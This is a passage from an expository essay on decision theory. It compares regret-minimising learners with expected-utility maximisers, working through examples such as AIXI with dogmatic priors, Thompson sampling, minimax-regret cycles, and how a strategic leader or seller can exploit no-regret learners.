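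An agent with sublinear regret also need not stop making mistakes. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) describes an agent choosing between two arms, one that always pays 0 and one that always pays 1. It pulls the bad arm in rounds 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, and the good arm in every other round. It makes only 20 mistakes in the first million rounds, but it never stops making them. *Asymptotic Convergence of Thompson Sampling* (2020) makes the general point that an agent with sublinear regret need not settle on one action, even when that action is clearly the best.

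When conditions change, low regret implies much less. Suppose the bridge is clear on odd days and the tunnel on even days. Each route is clear half the time, so a commuter who always takes the bridge has no regret, even though he is late every other day. A maximiser who has noticed the pattern is on time every day.

Some guarantees use a stronger comparator, the best policy for whatever environment the agent is in, but they usually hold only for a stated class of environments. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, an essay on the learning-theoretic approach to AI, shows how badly an agent can do outside the class. Its agent has a good action and a bad one, and sees a stream of zeros and ones that has no effect on its payoffs. The agent plays the bad action as long as the stream alternates perfectly, and switches permanently to the good action once the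 pattern breaks. In a bandit environment, where what the agent sees in each round depends only on its action in that round, the pattern soon breaks. If zeros and ones are equally likely, the agent plays the bad action for two rounds on average, so its regret is tiny. If the stream always alternates, the agent plays the bad action for ever. The guarantee doesn't rule out such an agent, though the essay's author concedes that the example is contrived, since it isn't clear why anybody would end up with one.

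Low regret, then, doesn't force an agent to maximise expected utility, and even agents with inconsistent preferences can achieve it.

### Why an agent that never randomises fails

The converse also fails. A perfectly consistent expected-utility maximiser can have very high regret, and one reason is that its choices may be predictable.

Suppose an agent never randomises, so its history fixes its next action. An adversary who knows how the agent works can predict each action, give it a payoff of 0, and give every other action a payoff of 1. After n rounds the agent has earned nothing. There are at least two actions, so the agent chose at least one of them in no more than half the rounds. That action paid 1 in all the other rounds, so always choosing it would have earned at least n/2. The agent's regret is therefore at least ½ per round, however long it plays. The proof works for every deterministic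 agent, including one that suspects the adversary's strategy and tries to outwit it. The adversary doesn't have to watch the agent play, because anyone who knows the agent's program can work out the whole sequence of payoffs beforehand.

Regular alternation can do the same damage without an adversary. Suppose the commuter always takes the route with the better record so far, and takes the bridge when the two are level. Hartline calls this rule "follow the leader" and notes that it is optimal when each day's payoffs are independent draws from the same unknown distribution. But if only the tunnel is clear on odd days and only the bridge on even days, the commuter is late every day. On day 1 the routes are level, so he takes the bridge. The tunnel then has the better record, so he takes it on day 2. That leaves the routes level again, and the pattern repeats. He would have been on time on half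 the days if he had always taken the same route, and he could have expected the same from tossing a coin every morning.

An agent must therefore randomise to guarantee low regret in every environment, but an expected-utility maximiser never has a positive reason to do so. The expected utility of a random mixture of policies is an average of the policies' expected utilities, so it can't be higher than the best of them. Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023) note in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning* that whatever prior an agent starts with (the probabilities it gives to the possible environments before it sees any evidence), some policy that never randomises is optimal for it. A maximiser that always follows such a policy fails the worst-case standard.

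The maximiser still meets the money-pump standard. It lost because it was wrong about the world, having judged the harmful sequence of payoffs unlikely. Few environments are designed to defeat one particular agent, so someone who finds the adversary far-fetched can reasonably give the theorem little weight. The next failure doesn't require an adversary.

### Beliefs that prevent an agent from learning

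An investor can put her money each year into a safe fund that pays 0.5 or into an untried one. She is certain that the untried fund pays at most 0.45, so she chooses the safe fund every year. In fact the untried fund pays 0.9, so she earns 0.4 a year less than she could. She sees only the returns of the fund she chooses, so she never gets evidence that she is wrong. After 10,000 years her regret would be 4,000, and it would keep growing at the same rate.

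Her preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy independence and continuity, so she can't be money-pumped. Someone who knew what the untried fund pays could win a bet with her about it, but this isn't a Dutch book, because she would have won the same bet if the fund had paid 0.4. She is coherent by the money-pump standard even though her regret is about as high as it could be.

She can miss the better fund even if she gives the truth a positive probability and acts optimally given her beliefs and preferences. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the untried fund pays 0.9, and that otherwise it pays 0.45. A single trial would tell her which, at a cost of at most 0.05. If she cares equally about 10,000 rounds, the trial is worthwhile as long as the chance of the higher payoff is more than about 1 in 80,000, so she tries the fund and learns whether it is better.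 But if each round matters to her 1% less than the one before, the trial is worthwhile only if that chance is more than about 1 in 800. At one in a thousand she never tries the fund, and if it does pay 0.9 she loses 0.4 a round for ever.

An agent who discounts the future and plays a two-armed bandit optimally may stop learning before finding the better arm. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019), a survey, traces this result to Rothschild in 1974 and adds that it holds only with discounting. In 1981 Kelly proved that the corresponding rule without discounting leads to complete learning.

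### A universal agent with a bad prior

Leike and Hutter prove a much more general version of this result in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015). It concerns AIXI, a theoretical agent that Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI maximises expected discounted reward under a prior that gives some probability to every environment a computer could simulate. Because this prior rules out no computable environment, AIXI is a natural candidate for the ideal expected-utility maximiser, though no computer can run it exactly.

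Leike and Hutter choose any rule of behaviour that a computer could follow, however foolish. They describe an environment that works normally as long as the agent obeys the rule, but gives it a reward of 0 for ever after its first disobedience. They call this outcome hell. Suppose that AIXI's prior gives hell a probability of about 99% and leaves 1% for a mixture of all the other possibilities, in which disobedience is harmless. As long as AIXI obeys, it sees exactly what it would see if there were no hell, so the evidence never changes those odds. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, AIXI expects at most about 0.01 from disobeying. It therefore obeys as long as it expects more than that from following the rule.

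With such a "dogmatic prior", AIXI can get stuck forever on any bandit arm that gives some reward. When predicting a sequence of zeros and ones, it may follow a rule that gets only a third of them right, which is worse than random guessing. It still learns to predict the results of its own actions correctly, but it never finds out what the actions it doesn't take would do.

A dominance test, like the one in the complete class theorem, does not exclude such agents if it covers all computable environments. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy then passes. For any policy, some environment gives high reward for following it and low reward for departing from it, so no other policy does at least as well in every environment. They also show that under some universal prior, doing nothing is almost optimal.

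These priors are artificial, and Leike and Hutter call the computing machines behind them unnatural. They also report that an attempt to define natural machines failed. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) still lists the problem these priors pose as a limitation of AIXI and repeats the usual remedy of making the agent explore more.

### When a maximiser does have low regret

*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* sets out a positive result about Bayesian regret, which is the average of an agent's regrets in all the environments it considers possible, weighted by its prior. An agent that maximises its expected payoff also minimises its Bayesian regret, because the comparator's expected payoff is the same whatever the agent does.

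If some policy has low regret in every environment the agent considers possible, its Bayesian regret is also low, and the maximiser's is no higher. If the maximiser's Bayesian regret per round is 0.00001 and it gave the true environment a probability of 0.001, its regret in that environment can't exceed 0.00001 / 0.001 = 0.01 per round. As the agent becomes more patient, its Bayesian regret goes to zero, and so does its regret in each environment to which it gave positive probability. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (2015) extends its regret analysis to the fully Bayesian maximiser for two-armed bandits.

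The result holds only if the true environment is among those the agent considers possible, which fails for the investor who was certain. The agent must also be patient enough to explore, which fails for the one who discounted heavily. Finally, a single policy must be able to do well in every environment. This fails for AIXI because of traps, which are actions whose consequences the agent can never undo. In the essay's example, going left on the first move leads to heaven and going right leads to hell in one environment, and the reverse is true in another. No policy, whether or not it maximises anything, has low regret in both.

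An expected-utility maximiser can have high regret and still have chosen sensibly. For example, an agent may be sensible to refuse to pull a lever that might be fatal, even if it forgoes a fortune and has high regret in the world where the lever was harmless. A worst-case standard weights every environment it covers equally, including those the agent has good reason to think unlikely.

### Thompson sampling

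Some algorithms use a prior but don't maximise expected utility under it. The best known is Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities and does whatever would be best if that hypothesis were true. It then updates its probabilities on what it sees and draws again. An investor using Thompson sampling who gives the untried fund a one-in-a-thousand chance of being better would try it about once every thousand rounds until she found out whether it was.

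*Thompson Sampling* (2012) proves that the method is asymptotically optimal for arms whose reward is either 0 or 1, meaning that its regret grows as slowly in the long run as a known lower bound allows. Leike and colleagues extend the analysis to any countable set of environments that contains the true one. They prove that regret is sublinear if the agent can recover from its mistakes and its discounting meets some mild conditions. Their agent keeps each hypothesis for a while before drawing another, so it has time to carry out a plan.

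Thompson sampling can behave very differently from an expected-utility maximiser. Suppose there are 101 arms. The first pays 0.999, exactly one of the other 100 pays 1, and the rest pay 0. The agent considers each of the 100 equally likely to be the one that pays 1. A maximiser who discounts the future by 1% a round always pulls the first arm, because an extra 0.001 a round isn't worth the search. Thompson sampling never pulls the first arm, because it isn't the best arm under any hypothesis. It tries the others one by one and wastes about 50 rounds on average before it finds the one that pays 1.

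Over the first 100 rounds, the maximiser's regret is 0.1 and Thompson sampling's is about 50. Kleine Buening and colleagues divide an agent's Bayesian regret into the regret that even the best policy for the prior would have and the agent's shortfall from that policy. Almost all of Thompson sampling's regret over these 100 rounds is shortfall. After 50,000 rounds the two agents' regret is about equal, and after a million the maximiser's is 1,000 while Thompson sampling's is still about 50. A maximiser that weighted all million rounds equally would have searched too.

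So Thompson sampling is a mistake in this example by the agent's own probabilities and discounting. It has low regret because it explores more than the prior justifies. This extra exploration is dangerous where there are traps. Leike and colleagues point out that an agent that is sure to become optimal eventually must explore every trap, in case it contains hidden treasure.

### The prior that makes the regret minimiser a maximiser

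We can partly reconcile the two standards by letting someone else choose the prior. Suppose the commuter has to choose a route once, and exactly one of the two is clear. He scores 1 if he takes the bridge and it is clear, 0.5 if he takes the tunnel and it is clear, since the tunnel is slower, and 0 if he takes the blocked route.

If he takes the bridge with probability p, his expected regret is 1 − p when the bridge is clear and 0.5p when the tunnel is clear. The larger of these is smallest when they are equal, at p = 2/3, so the lowest expected regret he can guarantee is 1/3.

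An opponent who picks the probability that the bridge is clear, and wants to maximise the commuter's expected regret, would choose 1/3. The bridge is then worth 1/3 × 1 and the tunnel 2/3 × 0.5, so the commuter expects to score 1/3 whatever he does. If he knew which route was clear, he would expect to score 2/3, so his expected regret is again 1/3.

The smallest regret that an agent can guarantee in the worst case equals the Bayesian regret of the best policy under the worst possible prior, which statisticians call the least favourable prior. The two are equal because of the minimax theorem, which John von Neumann proved for two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Lattimore and Szepesvári prove the equality for repeated decisions with finitely many actions, whatever the agent observes after each decision. *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*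 (2021) reports that it holds much more widely under mild technical conditions.

When a least favourable prior exists, the strategy with the smallest worst-case regret also maximises expected payoff for an agent who believes that prior. But other strategies maximise it too, so maximising expected utility doesn't guarantee that the agent will choose the one with the smallest worst-case regret. The commuter who thinks the bridge has a one-in-three chance of being clear is indifferent between the routes. Taking the bridge with probability 2/3 minimises his worst-case regret, but taking the tunnel for certain has the same expected payoff, and his regret is then 1 if the bridge was clear.

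The indifference is more striking over 10,000 days. Suppose both routes score 1 when clear, and a fair coin decides each morning which one is clear. Every method of choosing expects to be on time on 5,000 days. But the coin is unlikely to land heads exactly half the time, and the luckier route will have been clear on about 5,040 days on average. Every method therefore has an expected regret of about 40, so none can guarantee less than that against all sequences. Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009), in *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, show that in a broad class of problems the best achievable guarantee equals the largest expected regret that a random process can force on every method. Under the coin-tossing prior, a commuter who takes the bridge every day has the same expected score as one who uses exponential weights. Against the adversary described earlier,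 the first commuter's regret would be 10,000, because the bridge would be blocked every day and the tunnel always clear, while the second's could not exceed about 167.

Choosing a prior this way can be useful in practice. Kleine Buening and colleagues computed approximate worst-case priors for several learning problems and found that the resulting policies were more robust than those based on a uniform prior. They had to define "worst" by regret rather than payoff, because the prior with the lowest payoff may be one under which every reward is zero, so the agent's actions make no difference.

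But a least favourable prior depends on the payoffs as well as on the possible environments, so it isn't a belief in the ordinary sense. In the example with the slower tunnel, the prior probability that the bridge was clear was one in three. If the city widened the tunnel to make it as fast as the bridge, that prior probability would rise to one in two, even though nobody had learned anything new about traffic on the bridge.

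## Inconsistent agents with low regret

A commuter can learn his route by exponential weights, keep paying for nothing, and still have sublinear regret. Suppose he earns $1 each morning he gets to work on time. He parks in one of three equally good spaces, A, B and C. On days 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on through the perfect squares, he prefers B to A, C to B and A to C, and the attendant charges him a total of $1 to move from A to B to C and back to A. On every other day he refuses to swap spaces.

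Over 10,000 days he pays for 100 circles and loses $100. Over a million days he loses $1,000. The total keeps growing, but the average falls from 1 cent a day to 0.1 cents. In expectation, his mistakes about the route cost him at most about another $167 in the first 10,000 days and $1,665 in the first million. His regret is therefore at most about 2.7 cents a day over the first 10,000 days and 0.27 cents a day over the first million.

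He fails the money-pump standard on day 1, when he pays $1 for a space he already had, no matter how long he waits before doing it again. The regret standard divides his losses by the number of days, and this average goes to zero because the gaps between the squares keep widening. If he instead paid $1 for a circle every tenth day, he would lose an average of 10 cents a day forever and fail both standards. Low regret limits how much anyone can take from him in such trades, but not to zero.

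Low regret can even allow a great many wasted days. If he had paid for n^0.9 circles after n days, he would have wasted about 4,000 of the first 10,000 days and 250,000 of the first million, and his regret per day would still tend to zero.

So an inconsistent agent can have low regret. This example is contrived, since the circles have nothing to do with how he learns, but there is also a well-known decision rule whose inconsistencies come from the attempt to keep regret small.

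### An extra option that changes the choice

Minimax regret, which goes back to a 1951 paper by Savage, is a rule for making a single decision. For each possible state of the world, the agent works out how far each option falls short of the best option in that state. An option's largest shortfall is its maximum regret, and the agent picks the option whose maximum regret is smallest. The rule needs no probabilities, which makes it attractive to public planners. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (Anderson and Zachary, 2022) mentions proposals to use it for flood defences, waste management and the siting of facilities.

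One of their examples of an uncertain future is home heating in Britain, which may switch to hydrogen or to electric heat pumps. Suppose a planner has to choose one of these projects:

| Project | Payoff if hydrogen wins | Payoff if heat pumps win | Maximum regret, f and g only | Maximum regret, all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f, a hydrogen pipeline | 6 | 0 | 4 | 9 |
| g, a small grid upgrade | 0 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
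| h, a large grid upgrade | −1 | 9 | – | 7 |

If only f (the pipeline) and g are available, f falls short of the best available result by at most 4 and g by at most 6, so the planner picks f. Adding h raises the best result under heat pumps from 4 to 9. f now falls 9 short under heat pumps, while g's worst shortfall is still 6, under hydrogen, so the planner switches to g.

Yet g loses to each of the others in a choice between two. Against f, g has a maximum regret of 6 and f has 4. Against h, g has 5 and h has 1. h also beats f, with a maximum regret of 7 to f's 9. So the rule picks g when all three projects are available, even though it picks h over either of the others in a pair.

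This violates independence of irrelevant alternatives, under which a new option should not change the choice unless the agent picks the new option. (The independence axiom of expected-utility theory is a different condition, about gambles.) Anderson and Zachary warn that firms competing for a project could exploit the violation. The firm that submits g would lose to f, but it could win by also submitting h. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) gives a similar example and concludes formally that no preference ranking can represent regret minimisation. Representing it requires a choice function, which lists what the agent would pick from each menu.

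If the payoffs are utilities, no expected-utility maximiser would pick g from the three. Like the street vendor's newspapers, g does worse in either state than a coin toss between the other two options. The planner picks g because she isn't allowed to randomise. If she were, under minimax regret she would choose f with probability 7/16 and h with probability 9/16, which keeps her expected regret below 4 in either state.

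Minimax regret is inconsistent but can still perform well on average. Anderson and Zachary tested it on problems with three options and two equally likely scenarios, where each cost was a random number between 0 and 1. Its average cost was 0.3286, compared with 0.3429 for a rule that minimises the worst possible cost. Minimising expected cost, which is consistent, gives 0.325, the lowest average any rule can achieve without knowing the scenario. The average for minimax regret was about 1% higher than this.

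### A cycle from the same rule

With three states, minimax regret can also produce circular preferences.

| Option | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| g | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| h | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In a choice between f and g, the agent's maximum regret is 3 for f (in state 1) and 2 for g (in state 3), so it prefers g. Moving f's payoffs one state along gives g's, and moving g's one state along gives h's. By the same comparison, the agent therefore prefers h to g and f to h.

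Suppose somebody charges the agent a fee c to exchange f for g. The fee makes g worth c less in every state, so the maximum regret from swapping rises to 2 + c. The maximum regret from keeping f falls to 3 − c, because the agent gives up less in state 1 by refusing. The agent accepts if 2 + c is less than 3 − c, which is true for any fee below 0.5. At a fee of 0.4 per swap, it exchanges f for g, g for h and h for f, and ends up with f again but 1.2 poorer in every state.

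At each swap, the agent takes whichever of the two available options has the lower maximum regret. But minimising regret one pair at a time can leave an agent with more regret. Measured against all three options without fees, this agent's maximum regret rises from 3 when it starts with f to 4.2 when it gets f back.

### One decision and many rounds

Applying minimax regret to each decision separately does not guarantee low total regret over many rounds. Suppose an agent uses it to choose between f and g from the heating example in every round, and so always picks f. If heat pumps win every time, the agent does worse than g by 4 a round, and its regret after 10,000 rounds is 40,000. An agent using exponential weights would have learned to pick g. To get low regret over the whole run, the first agent would have to apply minimax regret once, at the start, to choose among strategies that cover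 all 10,000 rounds.

Low-regret learning can depend on the menu too, because the recommended learning rate for exponential weights rises with the number of actions. Suppose the commuter sets the rate for 10,000 days and two routes, and the bridge has been clear on 100 more days than the tunnel. He is then about 2.3 times as likely to take the bridge as the tunnel. If his list had included a third route that is always closed, the higher learning rate would have made him about 2.8 times as likely.

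### Algorithms that an agent would want to restart

Standard learning algorithms can also be inconsistent over time, as Schlag and Zapechelnyuk (2009) show in *Decision Making in Uncertain and Changing Environments*. In their example, a forecaster predicts sun or rain every day and compares herself with two experts, one who always predicts sun and one who always predicts rain. She never follows an expert whose average score is lower than her own unless both experts' averages are lower. They call this a better-reply strategy, and many low-regret algorithms work this way.

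Suppose it is sunny for 1,000 days, which she predicts correctly, and then it rains forever. When the rain starts, her score is 1,000 and the rain expert's is 0. She keeps predicting sun until he catches up, so she is wrong on all of the next 1,000 days. After 2,000 days, she and both experts each have a score of 1,000, so her regret is zero. But if she had restarted the algorithm on day 1,001, with no memory of the sunny days, she would soon have been predicting rain.

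Schlag and Zapechelnyuk call a strategy sequentially rational if a forecaster would have no reason to abandon it after any history. They require her expected future payoff, with later days discounted, to stay close to that of the best expert after every history. They prove that better-reply strategies based on past averages fail this test. However patient the forecaster is, after some histories she will fall short of the better expert by nearly half the maximum payoff or more. Exponential weights isn't a better-reply strategy, because it follows every expert with some probability, but it also does badly in the same weather. With a learning rate set for 2,000 days, it predicts rain on average on only about 37 of the 1,000 wet days.

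The forecaster can fix this by forgetting the past gradually, at a rate that depends on her patience. If she forgets too fast, she overreacts to recent days. When it rains on a random third of all days, for example, a short run of rain will make her predict more of it, though sun is still likelier. Schlag and Zapechelnyuk find a rate that balances this error against that of forgetting too slowly. With two experts, daily payoffs between 0 and 1, and an average horizon of a million days, her expected payoff then stays within 0.065 a day of the better expert's after every history. No strategy can do this when there is a known last day, because on that day she can guarantee only an even chance of being right.

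Statisticians who use minimax regret have a similar problem. A drug regulator may publish an approval rule before a trial and then, after seeing the data, want to reject a drug that meets it. Lim and Park (2026), in *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions*, note that this doesn't happen to an agent who maximises expected utility and updates by Bayes' theorem. When there is a least favourable prior, a minimax-regret rule also recommends the action that is best after updating that prior, but the regulator may not believe that prior. Under Lim and Park's alternative, she needs probabilities only for the data she might see. She can then evaluate each possible result by the method she would use once she had it, such as preparing for the worst case within a confidence region.

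### Does consistency across choices matter?

Defenders of minimax regret accept that it depends on the menu, and they have found axioms that allow this. Stoye's *Axioms for minimax regret choice correspondences* (2011) keeps a weaker form of independence from irrelevant alternatives. According to Anderson and Zachary, one of its axioms covers a new option that does no better in any state than the best existing option there. Adding such an option can't change the choice unless the agent picks it. For example, f still wins if a project that pays 1 in both heating scenarios is added to f and g. The axiom doesn't cover the large upgrade, because it pays 9 where the best existing project pays 4. Hayashi's *Regret aversion and opportunity dependence* (2008) axiomatises a wider family of rules, for agents who want to avoid regret but also consider some states likelier than others.

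The case for such rules is that they take account of how wrong a choice could turn out to be. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, compares them with two alternatives. Suppose an investor can put any share of her money into a venture. If she invests everything, she gains 9 in a boom and loses 1 in a slump. If she maximises her worst payoff, she will invest nothing, however large the possible gain. If she maximises expected payoff, she will almost always invest everything or nothing, and either could be a serious mistake. If she follows minimax regret, she will invest 90% and end up 0.9 short of the best choice in either a boom or a slump.

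In *Partial Prescriptions for Decisions with Partial Knowledge* (2008), the economist Charles Manski questions whether agents should have to be consistent. He argues that an agent wants to do well in the decision she actually faces, so what she would have chosen from another menu shouldn't matter. When she has no probabilities, he thinks the only advice everyone should accept is to avoid dominated options. Maximising expected utility and minimax regret are both acceptable ways to choose among the rest. Savage admitted that he couldn't say much about why consistency is desirable. The statistician Herman Chernoff objected to minimax regret in 1954 on the grounds that adding an undesirable option should not affect the choice, but Manski points out that Chernoff never argued that minimax regret leads to worse results.

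Manski's own example is a farmer with three identical fields. He can plant corn or soy in the first, soy or nothing in the second, and corn or nothing in the third. In one kind of season, corn earns 2 per field and soy loses 1. In the other kind, soy earns 2 and corn loses 1. If he plants corn in the first field, soy in the second and nothing in the third, he has chosen corn over soy, soy over nothing and nothing over corn. These choices form a circle, but they earn him a total of 1 in either season. Every plan without a circle earns 0 or less in one of the seasons.

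A defender of the axioms can accept this. The farmer is making one decision about his total profit, and a very cautious expected-utility maximiser would make the same one, so he isn't an inconsistent agent in the sense used here. The circle is a real inconsistency in another version, where he may plant only one field and must commit to a choice for each before he knows which it will be. Manski shows that no other plan dominates the circle even then. But if each field is equally likely to be the one he plants, the circle earns 1/3 on average in either season, while tossing a coin between two plans without a circle, (corn, soy, corn) and (soy, soy, corn), earns 1/2. Manski's position is therefore strongest when the agent has no idea how likely the different menus are.

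Manski also dismisses the usual money-pump story, arguing that an agent who knows several offers are coming should treat them as one decision. This would protect the agent that paid 1.2 to get f back. With a fee of 0.4 per trade, it would choose among f, g minus 0.4, h minus 0.8 and f minus 1.2. The last option has 1.2 more regret than f in every state, so the agent would never pick it.

The consistency theorist can reply that the agent still has to carry out its decision one offer at a time. If it decides to keep f and then applies the rule to the first offer alone, it will swap. Hayashi, though he sees the appeal of minimax regret, proves more generally that if an agent considers only the options still open and would never want to depart from an earlier plan, its choices can't depend on the menu. Far fewer alternatives to expected utility remain without that dependence. *Weighted Sets of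 Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) recounts Anscombe and Aumann's result that six axioms, including independence, characterise expected utility when they hold regardless of the menu.

Suppose the planner must either commit to h this year or give it up and choose between f and g next year. She would choose g from all three, so she gives up h. Next year only f and g are left, and the rule picks f, which had the highest maximum regret of the three when she made her plan. If she foresees this, she will commit to h this year, because h has a maximum regret of 7 and f has one of 9.

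She could also avoid the problem by remembering h and still measuring regret against all three projects next year, since she would then choose g as planned. Hayashi's proof excludes this by assuming that past options don't matter, much as Gustafsson's separability premise does. Thornley's policy for incomplete preferences also relies on the agent remembering what it turned down. Someone who thinks a rational agent may take past options into account can accept Hayashi's theorem and keep minimax regret.

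### Fixed payoffs and outcomes

One could object that none of these agents is really inconsistent, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. Perhaps the commuter enjoys having his car moved on perfect squares, and perhaps the planner regards "g when h was available" and "g when h wasn't available" as different outcomes. If we can choose the outcomes and payoffs after seeing the behaviour, we can always find a utility function that fits.

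The examples fix the outcomes and payoffs beforehand. The commuter cares about money and his parking space, and no utility function over those two fits his preferences on day 1. Redescribing what he wants could remove the inconsistency, but it would also change his regret. If each trip round the garage were worth $1 to him, he would be getting what he paid for, so his preferences would no longer be circular and the $100 he spent in the first 10,000 days would no longer count towards his regret.

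## How far a low-regret learner can be exploited

Low regret protects an agent's money, even if its preferences are inconsistent, as long as the agent is free to refuse. Suppose an exploiter offers an agent three trades in every round, and the agent accepts one of them or refuses them all. Refusing pays 0, so an agent that refused every time would finish with 0, and the best fixed action in hindsight does at least as well as that. If the agent's total is A, it falls short of the best fixed action by at least 0 − A, so its regret R satisfies

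R ≥ 0 − A, and therefore A ≥ −R.

The agent can't lose more than its regret, whatever trades the exploiter thinks of.

Suppose a trade can cost the agent up to 1 and never makes it a profit. With four actions and 10,000 rounds, an agent that uses exponential weights has expected regret of at most about 235, so its expected loss is no more than that. An agent that accepted the worst trade every time could lose 10,000. If a trade can also gain the agent up to 1, the range of payoffs doubles and the limit rises to about 471.

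An exploiter can get about half of the 235 simply by pricing all three trades at 1 in every round. The agent starts with equal weights on its four actions, so it accepts a trade three-quarters of the time at first, then less often as its losses grow. With the learning rate recommended for 10,000 rounds, its expected loss is about 119 by the time it has almost stopped trading.

### Scores and holdings

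The guarantee applies only to the quantity the agent uses to score its choices. The traveller with circular preferences pays $15 for each taxi ride round her triangle of cities. If each move is worth $20 to her, she scores each ride as a gain of $5. After 100 three-ride trips round the triangle, her score is $1,500, but she has $4,500 less than she started with. Refusing every ride would have scored 0, so she has nothing to regret by her own scoring. Measured in dollars, her regret is $4,500. Low regret protects an agent with circular preferences only if the agent learns from a quantity, such as money, that adds up consistently from one trade to the next.

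Like the bound for exponential weights, the guarantee doesn't cover actions that affect later payoffs. Real trades often affect them, because they change what the agent owns, which can change the value of refusing later offers.

For example, a woman owns a bicycle that saves her $1 a day in bus fares. On day 1 a dealer offers her $5 for it, and she accepts. From day 2 he offers to rent it to her for 90 cents a day, and she accepts every time because renting leaves her 10 cents better off than taking the bus. After 1,000 days she has gained $5 + 999 × $0.10 = $104.90. Refusing was worth $1 on day 1, when she still had the bicycle, and nothing on any later day, so by the usual calculation "always refuse" scores $1 and she has no regret. But if she had actually refused on day 1, she would have kept the bicycle and saved $1,000. Instead she sold it for $5 and paid $899.10 to rent it back.

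The usual calculation goes wrong because it changes the woman's answers but keeps the dealer's offers the same. In 2012, Raman Arora, Ofer Dekel and Ambuj Tewari proposed policy regret, which compares the agent's total with what it would have earned by taking one fixed action from the start, with the other side responding to that action. The woman's policy regret is $1,000 − $104.90 = $895.10.

Low policy regret is harder to achieve. No learner can guarantee it if one early move can spoil all later offers, for the same reason that no agent can guarantee low regret when an unmarked turn leads to a bad state it can never leave. If the effects of a move wear off after a few rounds, a learner can do better by repeating one action for a long stretch and judging it by the later rounds, after the effects of previous actions have worn off.

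### A leader who changes course

Even when holdings don't matter, a learner that keeps its money may let an opponent earn far more than a rational player would. Theorists measure this against the Stackelberg value, the most the opponent could earn by openly committing to one strategy, possibly a randomized one, if the other player then gave the best reply. The player who commits is called the leader.

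A leader can always earn about this much per round from a low-regret learner, as Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019), in *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, prove under a mild assumption about the learner's options. The leader only has to play the same strategy every round until the learner has found the best reply. Hartline calls a learner manipulable if there is some game in which some leader can earn lastingly more than the Stackelberg value. Deng and colleagues construct such a game for many standard algorithms. In this version of it, the first number in each cell is the leader's payoff and the second is the learner's:

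| | Left | Mid | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | 0, 0.1 | −2, −1 | −2, 0 |
| Down | 0, −1 | −2, 1 | 2, 0 |

The leader would like to play Down while the learner plays Right, which gives the leader 2, but it can't get this by committing to a strategy. If it commits to playing Up with probability p, the learner expects 1.1p − 1 from Left, 1 − 2p from Mid and 0 from Right. If p is below ½, the learner's best reply is Mid and the leader gets −2. If p is above about 0.91, the best reply is Left and the leader gets 0. In between, the best reply is Right and the leader expects 2 − 4p, which is never more than 0. The Stackelberg value is therefore 0.

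The leader does much better by playing Up for 5,000 rounds and Down for the next 5,000. Suppose the learner always plays the action with the best total so far:

| Rounds | Leader | Learner | Leader earns | Learner earns | Totals for Left, Mid and Right at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5,000 | Up | Left | 0 | 500 | 500, −5,000, 0 |
| 5,001–5,500 | Down | Left | 0 | −500 | 0, −4,500, 0 |
| 5,501–10,000 | Down | Right | 9,000 | 0 | −4,500, 0, 0 |

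The leader averages 0.9 a round, and would average closer to 1 if the payoff of 0.1 were smaller. The learner finishes with a total of 0. No fixed action would have given it more than 0, so its external regret is zero. Its swap regret is 4,500, because Mid would have given it 1 in every round in which it played Right. The learner doesn't switch to Mid because Mid's losses in the first half keep its total low, even though it has done well since the leader changed course.

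Exponential weights moves from one action to another more gradually, so the same plan earns the leader less, about 0.6 a round over 10,000 rounds and 0.87 over a million. Deng and colleagues prove that the manipulation works on every mean-based learner, meaning one that rarely plays an action whose total payoff so far is well below the best action's. The leader doesn't need to know which mean-based algorithm it faces or watch what the learner does.

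The leader's moves are fixed in advance and don't depend on what the learner does, so the learner's policy regret is also zero. The same plan could therefore exploit a learner that aimed for low policy regret.

### A seller who starts with free samples

Research on such manipulation began with auctions. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a seller who offers one item per round to a single buyer. It cites evidence that most advertisers' bids on the search engine Bing are consistent with no-regret learning, which makes the problem relevant in practice.

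In their example, the item is worth 25 cents to the buyer in half the rounds, 50 cents in a quarter and $1 in the other quarter. The buyer knows each round's value before he bids, and for each value he keeps a separate record of how well each bid has done. A fixed price of 25 cents, 50 cents or $1 would earn the seller an average of 25 cents a round, or $3,000 over 12,000 rounds.

Instead, the seller allows two bids: $0, which buys nothing, and $1, which always gets the item. The seller charges a $1 bidder nothing for the first 6,000 rounds and the full $1 after that.

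| Value of the item | Buyer's gain in the first half | What he does in the second half | Buyer's final gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 cents | $750 | Pays $1 until round 8,000, then bids 0 | $0 |
| 50 cents | $750 | Pays $1 until the end | $0 |
| $1 | $1,500 | Pays $1 until the end | $1,500 |

When the item is worth 50 cents, the buyer keeps paying $1 because his losses don't cancel his past gains from that bid until the last round. The seller earns $2,000 between rounds 6,001 and 8,000, when the buyer always buys, and another $2,000 over the last 4,000 rounds, when he buys half the time, for a total of $4,000.

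The item is worth 50 cents on average, so a seller could not expect to earn more than $6,000. Braverman and colleagues prove that the seller can get as close to this as it likes. It does this by adding more bids and timing the free and expensive periods so that the buyer always buys and has lost his gains at every value by the end. The method works on any mean-based buyer, and the seller doesn't have to know how often each value occurs. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) extends the result to auctions with several mean-based buyers.

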